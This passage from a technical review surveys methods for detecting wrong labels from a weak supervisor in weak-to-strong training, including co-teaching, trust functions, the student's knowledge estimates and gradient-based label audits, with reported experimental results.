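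A weak supervisor, rather than the student, can also decide whether to replace a label. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a method for written answers in which the supervisor compares each original answer with one from the student. The preferred answer goes into the training set, and the student then trains again from scratch. This worked better than using the comparisons to train the student directly with DPO, a standard preference-learning method, both with simulated supervisors and with people working under time pressure. However confident the student is, it cannot replace a label on its own, though an unreliable supervisor can still choose the worse answer.

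## Trials of loss-based selection and peer teaching with pretrained models

No published experiment appears to have run standard co-teaching, JoCoR or DivideMix on the language tasks that Burns and colleagues introduced for weak-to-strong training. The nearest trials share only part of that setup. In one, a weak model supervises a strong one, but the task is recognising photographs. Others train language models, but on labels that researchers flipped at random or took from a model larger than the student.

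Burns and colleagues tested one idea from research on noisy labels. They replaced cross-entropy with a noise-robust loss, which limits the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability, but saw no gain. One of the simplest such losses is 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for the given label. When p is 0.05, the gradient on the label's logit has a magnitude of 0.95 under cross-entropy but only about 0.05 under this loss. The label then has almost no effect, much as if small-loss selection had dropped it. Neither loss corrects an error that the student has already learned from its supervisor.

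The negative result is therefore some evidence against small-loss selection on the same tasks. The evidence is indirect because a robust loss can affect training from the first update, before the student has learned the task, whereas selection starts after a warm-up.

### A weak image model supervising a strong one

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) discuss small-loss selection for weak-to-strong training and decide against it. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an old image network that Burns and colleagues also used, and their student was DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. They trained only a linear classifier on top of each. The supervisor learned from the ImageNet training set and then labelled 40,000 other photographs for the student, which was tested on a further 10,000. The supervisor was much weaker than the student, and the wrong labels were its own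 mistakes.

A preliminary test used an earlier DINO model as the student and varied the supervisor's accuracy by stopping its training at different points. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was high when the supervisor's accuracy was nearly at the student's ceiling of 74%, and fell steadily as the gap widened.

Liu and Alahi accept the premise of small-loss selection but question how to decide how many examples to remove. Ranking by loss often works well when the error rate is known, and people usually learn the rate by having experts relabel a sample. People supervising a model more capable than themselves may have no such experts. Other methods estimate the rate without true labels, but they assume that models or examples are independent. Liu and Alahi report that these estimates were far from what they observed.

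A two-class example shows how badly the assumption can fail. The supervisor's accuracy, p, is 70%, and the student's is 80%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a fraction 0.2 + 0.6p of the examples. An estimator given the student's accuracy could then solve for p from the measured agreement.

| Share of the student's errors that the supervisor also makes | Agreement | Estimated error rate of the labels | True error rate |
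|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 62% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 74% | 10% | 30% |
| 75% | 80% | 0% | 30% |

The more errors the two models share, the cleaner the labels appear. In the last row the estimator would advise keeping every example.

The objection is weaker when some true labels are available. A random sample of 300 true labels would estimate the error rate in this example with a standard error of under three percentage points.

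Liu and Alahi's alternative needs no error rate. It uses several specialised supervisors and two consistency checks:

1. **Start with a generalist.** Train the student on the labels of one supervisor that covers all 1,000 classes.
2. **Bring in specialists.** Divide the classes between two supervisors, each of which knows only its own 500.
3. **Assign a specialist to each image.** Choose the one whose output is closest to the student's current prediction, and use its label.
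4. **Train local students.** Each one learns from a single specialist.
5. **Check teacher-student consistency.** Keep a label only if the local student agrees with the specialist that gave it.
6. **Check local-global consistency.** Keep it only if the local student also agrees with the main student.
7. **Retrain and repeat.** Train the main student on the remaining labels, then move to four specialists with 250 classes each, and then to eight with 125.

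In the experiments, two models counted as agreeing if they matched within the top three classes. This check is deliberately lenient and removes only the most suspicious labels in each round. It depends on a label's rank instead of the size of its loss, so a label with a probability of 0.04 and a loss of 3.2 can pass if only two classes are more likely.

This threshold does not work for two-class tasks, where every label is within the top three. A user would have to require an exact match, a crude rule that keeps only the labels the student already predicts.

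When each image was assigned to the right specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the supervisors' combined accuracy by more than five points. The student's own choices achieved about two thirds of that improvement. With eight specialists and both checks, PGR was more than 15% higher than with a single supervisor, for both hard and soft labels. Liu and Alahi do not specify whether the 15% is relative or in percentage points.

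They repeated the experiment on DomainNet, which has images in six styles, such as sketches, paintings and photographs, with one specialist for each style. PGR rose by 17% with hard labels and 14% with soft ones. They also trained students on the specialists' labels without the checks, to separate the effects of the two parts of the method. Specialists alone improved PGR, and adding the checks improved it further in every ImageNet setting. On DomainNet, going from two specialists to six helped especially when the checks were on.

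These results support filtering by agreement, but they do not show that it works better than small-loss selection, which Liu and Alahi did not run as a baseline. Small-loss selection with a cut-off based on even a rough estimate of the error rate might have done as well.

The checks can also miss mistakes made by the main student. If it mistakes a wolf for a dog, it may assign the image to a specialist that does not cover wolves, whose label will then be wrong. A local student trained on that specialist's labels will probably agree with it. The remaining check compares the local student with the main student, which made the original mistake.

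### Preference labels flipped at random

A reward model gives each chatbot reply a score, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The model learns from pairs of replies, each with a label for the better one. Its loss depends on the margin, which is the score of the preferred reply minus the score of the other:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13. If the label is flipped, the margin becomes −2 and the loss 2.13.

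In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) adapted co-teaching to reward modeling. They trained two reward models, both starting from Llama-3.2-3B, a pretrained three-billion-parameter language model. The original labels came from people in one dataset and from GPT-4's scores in another, so this was not weak supervision. Zhang and colleagues then flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random.

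At the start of each epoch, the method sorts all pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, so that training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. Within each batch, the models then exchange their lowest-loss pairs, as in co-teaching. They kept 80% of pairs with no flips or 20% flips, and 70% with 40% flips.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, after training on the human-labelled data. The fourth row is close to standard co-teaching.

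| Training | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model that selects its own pairs | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| One model, sorted data, no selection | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models that exchange pairs | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models, sorted data and exchange | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Exchanging pairs outperformed self-selection by at least 3.7 points at every noise level. This is the clearest evidence that a second network can help when both start from the same pretrained language model.

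However, sorting the data, without selection, accounts for about 7 of the 10 to 11 points gained over ordinary training. The full method also gained slightly more with no labels flipped than with 40% of labels flipped, so removing flipped labels cannot explain all of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original data already contained many unreliable preferences. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the advantage with 40% of labels flipped was only 1.1 points.

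The sorting also interferes with the selection, because a large margin means a low loss. If the ranking were perfect and 40% of the labels were wrong, the last 40% of the batches would contain only wrong labels, and the method would still train on 70% of every batch. Label precision would be 60%, the same as without selection. The selection can therefore work only if the ranking is imperfect enough that correct and wrong labels share a batch. A single cut-off across the dataset would avoid this problem.

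The results also depended on the share of pairs each model dropped. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 69.8% when each model dropped 10% of the pairs, 73.6% at 20%, 74.4% at 30% and 69.8% at 40%. Dropping a share equal to the injected error rate was thus clearly worse than dropping 20% or 30%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether the loss identifies wrong labels. After training with 40% of labels flipped, they took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of these pairs, 78% had flipped labels for an ordinary reward model and 83% for their method. Dropping them would raise label precision from 60% to about 85% and 89%, respectively. A pretrained model's loss can thus separate random errors from correct labels well, even at the end of training and without a peer model.

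Pairing peers from different model families brought no consistent benefit. Without flips, a Llama and a Qwen, both with three billion parameters, reached 78.8% as a pair, about one percentage point above two Llamas or two Qwens. With larger models, a mixed pair reached 85.1%, compared with 86.2% for two Qwens and 81.2% for two Llamas.

Two Qwen models with three billion parameters also outperformed one ordinary Qwen model with seven billion, 77.2% to 73.0%. Training the pair took slightly more computation but less memory and time.

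*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) used three reward models to train a simulated robot arm. The reward models started with random weights, so the trial does not test pretrained students. Each label identifies which of two short clips of the robot shows more progress. In the first set of experiments, a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, and the researchers flipped 20% to 40% of them.

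The first of the three models picked low-loss pairs for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. The keep rate was 60%. In the main experiments, the robot also learned from one to three expert demonstrations.

On a hammering task with 40% of the labels flipped, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Given the keep rate, the selection must have kept about 80% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones. Having each model select labels for the next in a circle gave a higher success rate than having each select for itself, which did better than no selection.

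On a button-pressing task with the same noise, the robot failed completely without selection. It succeeded about 40% of the time with the three models and about 90% of the time when one demonstration was added. The demonstration so contributed at least as much as the selection, although the robot did not perform well with a demonstration and no selection.

### Real errors from larger labellers

Huang and colleagues then replaced the program with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a vision-language model that compared images of the two clips. It got 36.4% of the labels wrong on a drawer-opening task. An earlier method that trained on all of Gemini's labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration. The three-model method succeeded about 90% of the time.

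The robot had also succeeded more than 80% of the time on this task with 40% random flips, so Gemini's errors were apparently no harder to handle than random ones. But the main experiments gave the method two demonstrations on this task. If it also had two here, the comparison with the earlier method was unequal. Huang and colleagues do not report label precision for Gemini's labels, so it is unclear how many of its errors the selection removed.

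Both methods did poorly on two other tasks, where up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong. When there are only two possible answers, labels that are right half the time are no more informative overall than coin flips.

Standard co-teaching and DivideMix have been tested at least once on real language-model errors. Rahman and Caragea (2025) used them as baselines for their own method in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*. Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, labelled the text without being shown any examples, and pairs of RoBERTa-base, a much smaller pretrained model, learned from its labels. The models classified film, product and business reviews, news articles and questions from a website.

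The labeller, Phi-3, was far larger than the students but had a mean error of 25% on these tasks. BERT, which is similar in size to the students, had a mean error of about 21% after training on all the true labels. A student could therefore become more accurate than its labeller, as in weak-to-strong training.

| Method | Mean error on five datasets |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 answering directly | 25.0% |
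| Co-teaching | 25.4% |
| DivideMix | 24.9% |
| Rahman and Caragea's method | 23.3% |

On average, co-teaching and DivideMix produced students about as accurate as the labeller, Phi-3. On film reviews the students did much worse, with error rates of 9.0% for co-teaching and 7.7% for DivideMix, compared with 4.8% for Phi-3. In another test, on paraphrase, inference and common-sense questions, co-teaching again roughly matched Phi-3, with an error rate of 22.6% compared with 22.2%.

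A model that only matches its labeller can still improve on ordinary training. On three of the five datasets, Rahman and Caragea fine-tuned two RoBERTa models on all of Phi-3's labels plus a small human-labelled set, and averaged the models' predictions. The mean error was 37.2%, while co-teaching's mean error on the same datasets works out to 35.7%.

Their own method keeps every example and gives it a weight. For each Phi-3 label, each network records its average probability over the epochs so far (c) and the standard deviation of that probability (v). The first network supplies weights of c + v for the second, and the second supplies weights of c − v for the first. A label with c = 0.5 and v = 0.4 in both networks would get a weight of 0.9 in the second network and 0.1 in the first. The networks therefore learn differently from the ambiguous labels, which helps keep them from becoming too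 similar. Without v, the mean error rose by 0.9 points.

On the dataset of website questions, correct labels tended to get higher weights than wrong ones, which is direct evidence that the students' predictions helped identify real language-model errors. But the first weights came from networks trained on human labels, and the method fine-tuned both networks on those labels again at the end. Rahman and Caragea report the same co-teaching result for every number of human labels, which suggests that co-teaching did not use them. Part of the method's advantage over co-teaching may therefore come from the extra human labels.

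In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) studied images taken from cars. They used OWLv2, a vision-language model with 153 million parameters, to draw boxes around vehicles, people and other objects. They then trained two YOLOv5m detectors, with 21 million parameters each, on these boxes. The detectors started from random weights, so only OWLv2 was pretrained.

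An image can contain both correct and wrong boxes. Standard co-teaching ranks whole images by loss, so it discards correct boxes along with wrong ones. Bhaskar and colleagues instead have the detectors rank and exchange individual objects. The share of objects dropped rises from zero to 20% over the first 150 epochs.

The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100. Here, a predicted box is correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

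| Training | KITTI | ACDC (bad weather) | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 itself | 32.3 | 18.8 | 30.8 |
| One detector, all of OWLv2's labels | 31.1 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| One detector, labels from several altered copies of each image | 37.2 | 25.4 | 37.4 |
| Co-teaching on whole images | 39.4 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| Co-teaching on single objects | 46.6 | 27.3 | 43.2 |
| One detector, true labels | 90.3 | 29.6 | 51.9 |

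Treating OWLv2 as the supervisor gives PGRs of 0.25, 0.79 and 0.59 for co-teaching on single objects, and 0.12, 0.40 and 0.29 on whole images. The co-teaching detectors trained for 300 epochs and the detector that used all of OWLv2's labels trained for 200, which may explain some of the difference between them. Whole-image co-teaching did slightly worse than a single detector with better labels on two datasets.

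Bhaskar and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap on KITTI, where PGR was low, to objects that OWLv2 failed to label. Methods that only remove labels cannot supply these missing ones. Replacing 10% of the labels with true ones raised the score from 46.6 to 58.0, and replacing 25% raised it to 77.8.

The results also depended on which parts of the loss were used for ranking. YOLO's loss has one term for the position of the box, one for the class, and one for whether any object is present. Ranking by position and class gave 46.6 on KITTI, while adding the object-presence term gave 43.8 and ranking by class alone gave 4.5. Anyone applying selection to outputs with several parts should test which parts of the loss identify errors.

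### A language model and a graph network that label for each other

In *Beyond the Golden Teacher*, Peng, Gu and colleagues (2026) paired Llama-3-8B with a graph network of roughly 100,000 parameters. Llama classifies a document from its text, which in their experiments includes the titles of linked documents. The graph network works mainly from the links between documents, such as citations between papers. In the hardest setting, only three examples of each class had true labels.

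In each round, both models label the same 1,500 documents, and each trains on the other's most confident labels. The share of labels exchanged starts low and rises as the models improve, whereas the keep rate in standard co-teaching falls.

Peng and colleagues call this a small-loss criterion, but a low loss here means that a model is confident in its own label, whereas in earlier sections it meant that the model agreed with a label from elsewhere. The graph network computes its loss against its own predicted class, and the language model uses the lowest probability it gave to any token in its answer.

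The graph network's teaching of Llama-3 resembles weak-to-strong training, because on five of the six datasets the graph network, trained on three examples per class, was less accurate than Llama-3 without any training. On a large network of computer science papers in 40 categories, the graph network's accuracy was 39.8% and Llama-3's was 50.4%, which rose to 69.9% after co-teaching. The best earlier method, in which a graph network judges labels but does not learn in return, reached 62.2%. Peng and colleagues report Llama-3's best test accuracy across all rounds, so their result looks somewhat better than it would if they had chosen a stopping point in advance.

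The selected labels were more accurate than average. On Cora, a smaller citation network, 97% to 100% of the labels that the graph network passed on were correct, compared with 88% of a random selection. The accuracy of Llama-3's selected labels rose from 80% to about 87% over the rounds.

The models helped each other partly because they misclassified different papers. Before co-teaching, the graph network misclassified about 85% of papers with a single link, because one link gave it little information, while Llama-3's error rate was about 50% regardless of the number of links. Pairing models with different inputs may therefore give more varied errors than pairing two language models from different developers, which read the same text.

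Mutual teaching had a large effect on accuracy. When Peng and colleagues stopped updating the graph network after the first round, accuracy on PubMed, a set of medical papers, fell from 91.3% to 76.7%. They also added a preference-learning step. If Llama-3 changes its answer between two rounds and the new answer matches the graph network's, this step trains Llama-3 to prefer the new answer. Without it, accuracy was 89.4%.

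They also tried keeping only the documents on which both models agreed. This lowered accuracy on Citeseer, another citation network, from 77.1% to 72.2%. A likely reason is that Llama-3 learns little from a label that matches its own answer. Small-loss selection has the same drawback in weak-to-strong training, because it tends to reject the correct labels that the student would learn the most from.

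## Other signals of a correct weak label compared with the student's loss

Training already computes the student's loss, but the loss no longer reveals a supervisor's error once the student has learned that error. Signals from the weak supervisor do not weaken in this way, because the supervisor stays the same while the student trains. Other signals come from a second supervisor, a test of the student's existing knowledge, or the student's gradients. Most of them require something the loss does not, such as true labels from a related task.

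### The weak supervisor's confidence

The alternative that takes the least compute is the probability that the weak supervisor gives to its own label. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. They saw the same pattern on language tasks and chess puzzles.

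The supervisor's confidence usually predicted its accuracy well, so the filter probably raised label precision. But it removed at least 80% of the data, including most of the hard examples. In a separate experiment with true labels and training sets of equal size, Burns and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples.

Filtering by confidence also keeps wrong labels when the supervisor is confident in them. A supervisor that takes sarcasm literally may be sure that a sarcastic review is positive. Consistency across repeated answers, which Shi and colleagues used to filter mathematics problems, has the same weakness.

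### Agreement between supervisors

A second supervisor can expose errors that only one of the two makes. But with two classes, supervisors that are both wrong always agree, so a filter that keeps only the labels they agree on will retain every error they share. With more classes, they can choose different wrong answers, but they often choose the same one. In the most striking case Kim and colleagues found, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

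Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, measure how well several labellers agree on an example and on the 20 examples most similar to it. This can flag a label from an area where the labellers often disagree, but not an error they all make throughout an area. Liu and Alahi's consistency checks, which compare students with supervisors, also miss shared errors.

### Trust functions

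A trust function is a small network that predicts whether a weak label is correct from the supervisor's internal activations. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, in *Trust Functions*, build and use one as follows:

1. **Collect examples of right and wrong answers.** Run the weak supervisor on a dataset with true labels and mark each of its answers as right or wrong.
2. **Record the hidden state.** For each answer, save the activations in the supervisor's last layer at the final token.
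3. **Train the trust function.** Train a small network to predict from these activations whether the answer is right. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the trust score.
4. **Filter the weak labels.** Run the supervisor on the unlabelled target data, score its labels, and train the student on those with the highest scores.

This adds little computation, because the supervisor already produces the hidden states when it labels the data. However, performance depends heavily on which activations are used. On chess puzzles, AUROC was 0.96 with the last token of the answer, 0.77 with an average over all the answer's tokens, and 0.74 with the last token of the question.

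The amount of labelled data matters too. AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

The table gives results for four combinations of supervisor and task. MMLU is a large set of exam questions, and OMNI-MATH contains olympiad problems.

| Target task | Weak supervisor | Source of true labels | AUROC | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, five multiple-choice datasets | Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | 0.92 | 98% |
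| Mathematics, OMNI-MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 0.83 | 69% |
| Mathematics, MATH | Gemma3-1B | GSM8K | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Other puzzles from the same collection | 0.91 | 95% |

The two mathematics rows have almost the same AUROC but very different label precision. Precision also depends on how many labels were correct before filtering and how many the filter keeps. On MATH, the filter kept only 500 of about 7,500 labels.

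The general-knowledge AUROC of 0.92 is an average of widely varying scores. AUROC was at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and the two ARC datasets, which contain science questions, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. Overlapping data may explain the near-perfect scores. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 100,000 labelled MMLU examples, but MMLU has only about 16,000 questions. MMLU's auxiliary training file is about the right size, and it includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If they used that file, the trust function had trained on the true answers to some of the questions whose labels it later scored. The results on SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore a safer guide to its performance on new data.

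### How students trained on trusted labels perform

The next table gives the accuracy of the resulting students. Every method in a column selects the same number of examples. The supervisors are Qwen3-0.6B for the Qwen3-14B students, OLMo2-1B for the OLMo2-13B students, and Qwen3-1.7B for the student tested on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training data | General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | AIME, Qwen3-8B | Chess, Qwen3-14B | Chess, OLMo2-13B |
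|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 73.8% | 18.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weak labels | 86.0% | 74.7% | 26.0% | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Labels with high supervisor confidence | 85.7% | 75.1% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 40.7% |
| Labels on which two supervisors agree | 85.1% | 76.7% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Labels with high trust scores | 87.1% | 80.9% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| True labels | 87.0% | 81.2% | 27.4% | 39.9% | 54.5% |

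Trust scores gave the best result with weak labels in every column, but not for every student. On chess, Qwen3-4B did better with the supervisor's confidence (36.9%) than with trust scores (35.4%).

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the share of the gain from training on true labels that each method recovers. They measure the gain from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's. The difference matters on AIME, where the supervisor scores only 4.3%, so the Qwen3-8B student would have a PGR of 0.63 before any training.

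On general knowledge, selecting by trust score beat random selection by 1.1 points for Qwen3-14B and 6.2 points for OLMo2-13B. About four fifths of OLMo2-13B's gain came from OpenBookQA, where the AUROC is suspiciously high. On SciQ and SocialIQA, the two students gained between 0.3 and 2.5 points.

Selection of any kind helped little on AIME, since random weak labels already recovered 83% of the gain from true labels. Earlier research also found that Qwen models can improve in this kind of reinforcement learning even when the rewards are uninformative, so a test with Llama-3.1-8B is more useful. The untrained student scored 45.8% on MATH problems. Training on random labels from Gemma3-1B lowered its score to 43.0%, and training on confident ones lowered it to 41.3%. Trusted labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels.

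On chess, Qwen3-14B did better when trained on trusted labels than on true ones. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's, accuracy was 43.6%, almost as high as with the supervisor's moves. The selected puzzles were easier than average, so a fair test of the trust scores needs a control matched for difficulty, which the next section covers.

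In a chain of Qwen3 models where each student supervised the next, larger one, the final Qwen3-14B reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% for a chain that used random weak labels.

OLMo2-13B benefited much less on chess, where it was 13 points less accurate with trusted labels than with the same number of true ones. The chess trust function requires labelled puzzles from the target collection, and with enough of them it may be better to train the student on them directly.

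A trust function has to be trained on data that resembles the target task in format as well as subject. One trained on chess puzzles had an AUROC of only 0.56 on the multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing.

In the general-knowledge experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the target's true labels to decide how many examples to keep, up to 2,000. In practice, a user would have to choose the number without those labels or check a small sample. For the second option, Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide a bound on the share of wrong labels.

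The experiments support trust scores over random selection and the supervisor's confidence. They do not show that a trust function works better than small-loss selection, because they did not include the student's early loss as a baseline.

### What hidden states add and what they miss

Part of a trust function's advantage may come from its labelled training data, because the confidence and agreement baselines were not trained on labelled data. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to other information about an answer. They first trained a classifier on the question, the answer, the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the consistency of repeated answers, and then added the hidden states.

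In tests of two models on computer security questions, using hidden states raised AUROC by no more than 0.004 when the models had to recall identifiers, partly because the classifier without them was already nearly perfect. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gain fell to 0.04 when the classifier without hidden states also had the full response. A simple classifier on the supervisor's outputs is therefore a reasonable first thing to try for anyone with enough labelled data for a trust function.

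Hidden states are least useful for detecting errors that resemble normal recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in text, so the model produces the wrong answer much as it would recall a correct fact about him.

To find errors driven by a learned association, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They counted an error as this kind if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. About 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors met this condition, and the share was about 29% for the most popular subjects.

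Existing detection methods based on hidden states or confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the others. Trust functions were not among the methods tested, but they use the same kind of hidden state and probably have the same weakness. A strong student that learned from similar text may share these associations. If so, its loss on the wrong labels would be low, and combining the loss with a trust score would still fail to detect them.

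### Whether the student already knows the answer

A high loss may mean that the weak label is wrong or that the student is. The selective training method by Lang and colleagues, introduced in the section on relabelling, is meant to distinguish these cases by estimating whether the student can answer the question correctly. If it probably can, its answer replaces the weak label.

To train this estimate, they show the student four worked examples, ask it questions with true answers from a different dataset, usually ARC, and record whether it answers each one correctly. The student then learns to predict this result from the question alone, using an added output layer.

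Questions that the student probably cannot answer keep their weak labels, with a small adjustment called graph smoothing:

smoothed label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the batch

The average gives the most weight to examples whose internal representations are most similar, and it includes the student's own answers to questions the student probably knows. If the weak label gives "correct" a probability of 0.7 and the weighted average is 0.2, the smoothed label is 0.65. Smoothing cannot move a probability by more than 0.1, so it can only reverse labels that were already close to 0.5.

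The table gives PGR with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Best of four other losses | 60% | 40% | 36% |
| Selective training | 71% | 41% | 45% |
| Selective training without smoothing | 67% | 38% | 38% |
| Knowledge prediction learned but not used for selection | 64% | 33% | 30% |

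Selective training had the highest PGR on all three datasets, but its lead on BoolQ is less than 0.1 points of accuracy. The last row shows a test of whether the gain comes only from the extra true labels. Learning to predict what it knew helped the student even when the predictions did not affect the labels, but using them to choose labels added another 7 to 15 points of PGR.

The classifiers transfer less well to tasks unlike those they were trained on. A classifier trained on ARC had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It scored 0.48 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on GSM8K.

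A student's estimate of which questions it can answer correctly may also be wrong. In a related test, Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions that it would answer incorrectly. The model learned to refuse 82% of these questions when the error had no strong association behind it, but only 33% when the error came from a learned association. In selective training, a student that overestimates its knowledge can replace a correct weak label with a wrong answer.

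### Finding wrong labels in a trained model

The student's gradients can still identify wrong labels after its loss on them has fallen close to zero. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, propose a test that uses the pattern of each gradient across the weights and ignores its overall size. They call it the label-swap audit:

1. Compute the gradient for each example with its given label, using some of the weights in the last four blocks of the network.
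2. Take the absolute value of every entry and divide by their total. This removes the overall size, which shrinks as the model fits the label.
3. Average these patterns over all the examples with the same given label.
4. Find the other class whose average pattern is closest to the example's, and recompute the gradient with that class as the label.
5. Flag the example if its pattern fits the new class better than it fitted the old one.

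Suppose a model has fully fitted a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". The gradient still combines activations typical of cats with an error signal for the label "dog", so its pattern matches neither class well. Changing the label to "cat" makes the pattern match the cat class.

The audit needs no true labels, but it needs gradients for individual examples. It took 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 images, and 16 minutes for 5,000 news articles with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters.

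Li, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image networks for 40 epochs, by which time the networks had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. They compared the audit with the loss at the end of training and after two epochs. The table gives AUROC. The first three rows use human labels, about 40% of which were wrong.

| Labels and network | Loss, end | Audit, end | Loss, epoch 2 | Audit, epoch 2 |
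|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, ViT-S | 0.757 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100N, ViT-S | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100N, ConvNeXt-T | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, ViT-S | 0.757 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

The audit is far better than the loss at the end of training. However, the early loss is almost as good as the early audit and better than the late audit in three of the four rows. Someone who controls the training run can therefore get most of the benefit by saving the losses from an early checkpoint. The audit is more useful to someone who has only the finished model and its training data.

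These results are also good evidence that a pretrained network's early loss can expose human errors, but Li, Fan and colleagues did not test whether it would expose a weak model's errors.

At the end of training, both the audit and the loss were less accurate on text than on images. Across nine combinations of dataset and language model, the audit averaged an AUROC of 0.72 and the loss averaged 0.56. The paper does not report the early loss for text.

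Removing the flagged images and retraining raised test accuracy from 77.3% to 90.2%, averaged over 11 sets of noisy labels. Removing the same number of images with the highest final loss gave 85.8%. This comparison understates what small-loss selection could do, because the losses came from the end of training.

Errors on ambiguous examples are the hardest for the audit to find. In CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the wrong labels that confused broad groups of classes, but only 28% of those that confused classes within a group, such as two kinds of tree. On another dataset with human labels, it found 11% to 18% of the errors on images that people often disagree about and 39% of the other errors. A weak supervisor's errors are probably also concentrated on difficult inputs, so the audit may miss many of them.

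### Choosing a signal

None of these experiments compares the student's early loss with a trust function on the same weak labels. The loss is a reasonable first choice when the student is much stronger than its supervisor and early checkpoints are available. A trust function makes more sense when there are thousands of true labels for a task in the same format, or when the student learns its supervisor's errors too quickly for a warm-up to be useful.

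The two signals could also be combined. A label with a high loss and a high trust score may be a correct answer that the student has not yet learned, which small-loss selection would wrongly discard. A label with a low loss and a low trust score may be an error that the student also makes. A few hundred true labels from the target task would be enough to test whether the combination improves on either signal alone.

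| Signal | Requirements beyond the weak labels | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Student's early loss | A checkpoint from before the student learns its supervisor's errors | Errors the student already shares or learns quickly |
| Supervisor's confidence | The supervisor's probabilities | Confident mistakes |
| Agreement between supervisors | A second supervisor | Mistakes both supervisors make |
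| Trust function | The supervisor's hidden states and true labels from a task in the same format | Probably mistakes that resemble normal recall |
| Student's knowledge of the answer | True labels from a similar task | Wrong labels on questions the student cannot answer, and the student's own misconceptions |
| Label-swap audit | A trained model and its gradients for individual examples | Confusions between similar classes and errors on ambiguous inputs |

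## Checking a selected set before and after training

Whatever signal ranks the weak labels, the user needs to know how many of the selected labels are correct and whether selecting them improved the student. The user can check the first by auditing the selected labels before training, and the second by training control students for comparison.

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 examples, 7,000 of them correctly, and a selection rule keeps 6,000. The table shows two possible outcomes and a random selection of the same size.

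| Selection | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good case | 5,600 | 400 | 93% | 80% |
| Bad case | 4,500 | 1,500 | 75% | 64% |
| Random | 4,200 | 1,800 | 70% | 60% |

A student with enough capacity can fit all 6,000 labels in any of these rows, so the training loss can be equally low in each. To tell the rows apart, the user has to compare some of the labels with the correct ones.

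### Auditing labels before training

An audit has four steps:

1. **Fix the plan.** Choose the selection rule, its cut-off and the size of the audit before seeing any true labels.
2. **Draw a random sample of the selected examples.** Picking the ones that look doubtful would make the error rate seem too high.
3. **Get reliable labels for the sample.** The people who provide them should not see the weak label or its loss, which could influence their answers.
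4. **Count the errors and calculate an upper bound** on the error rate of the whole selected set.

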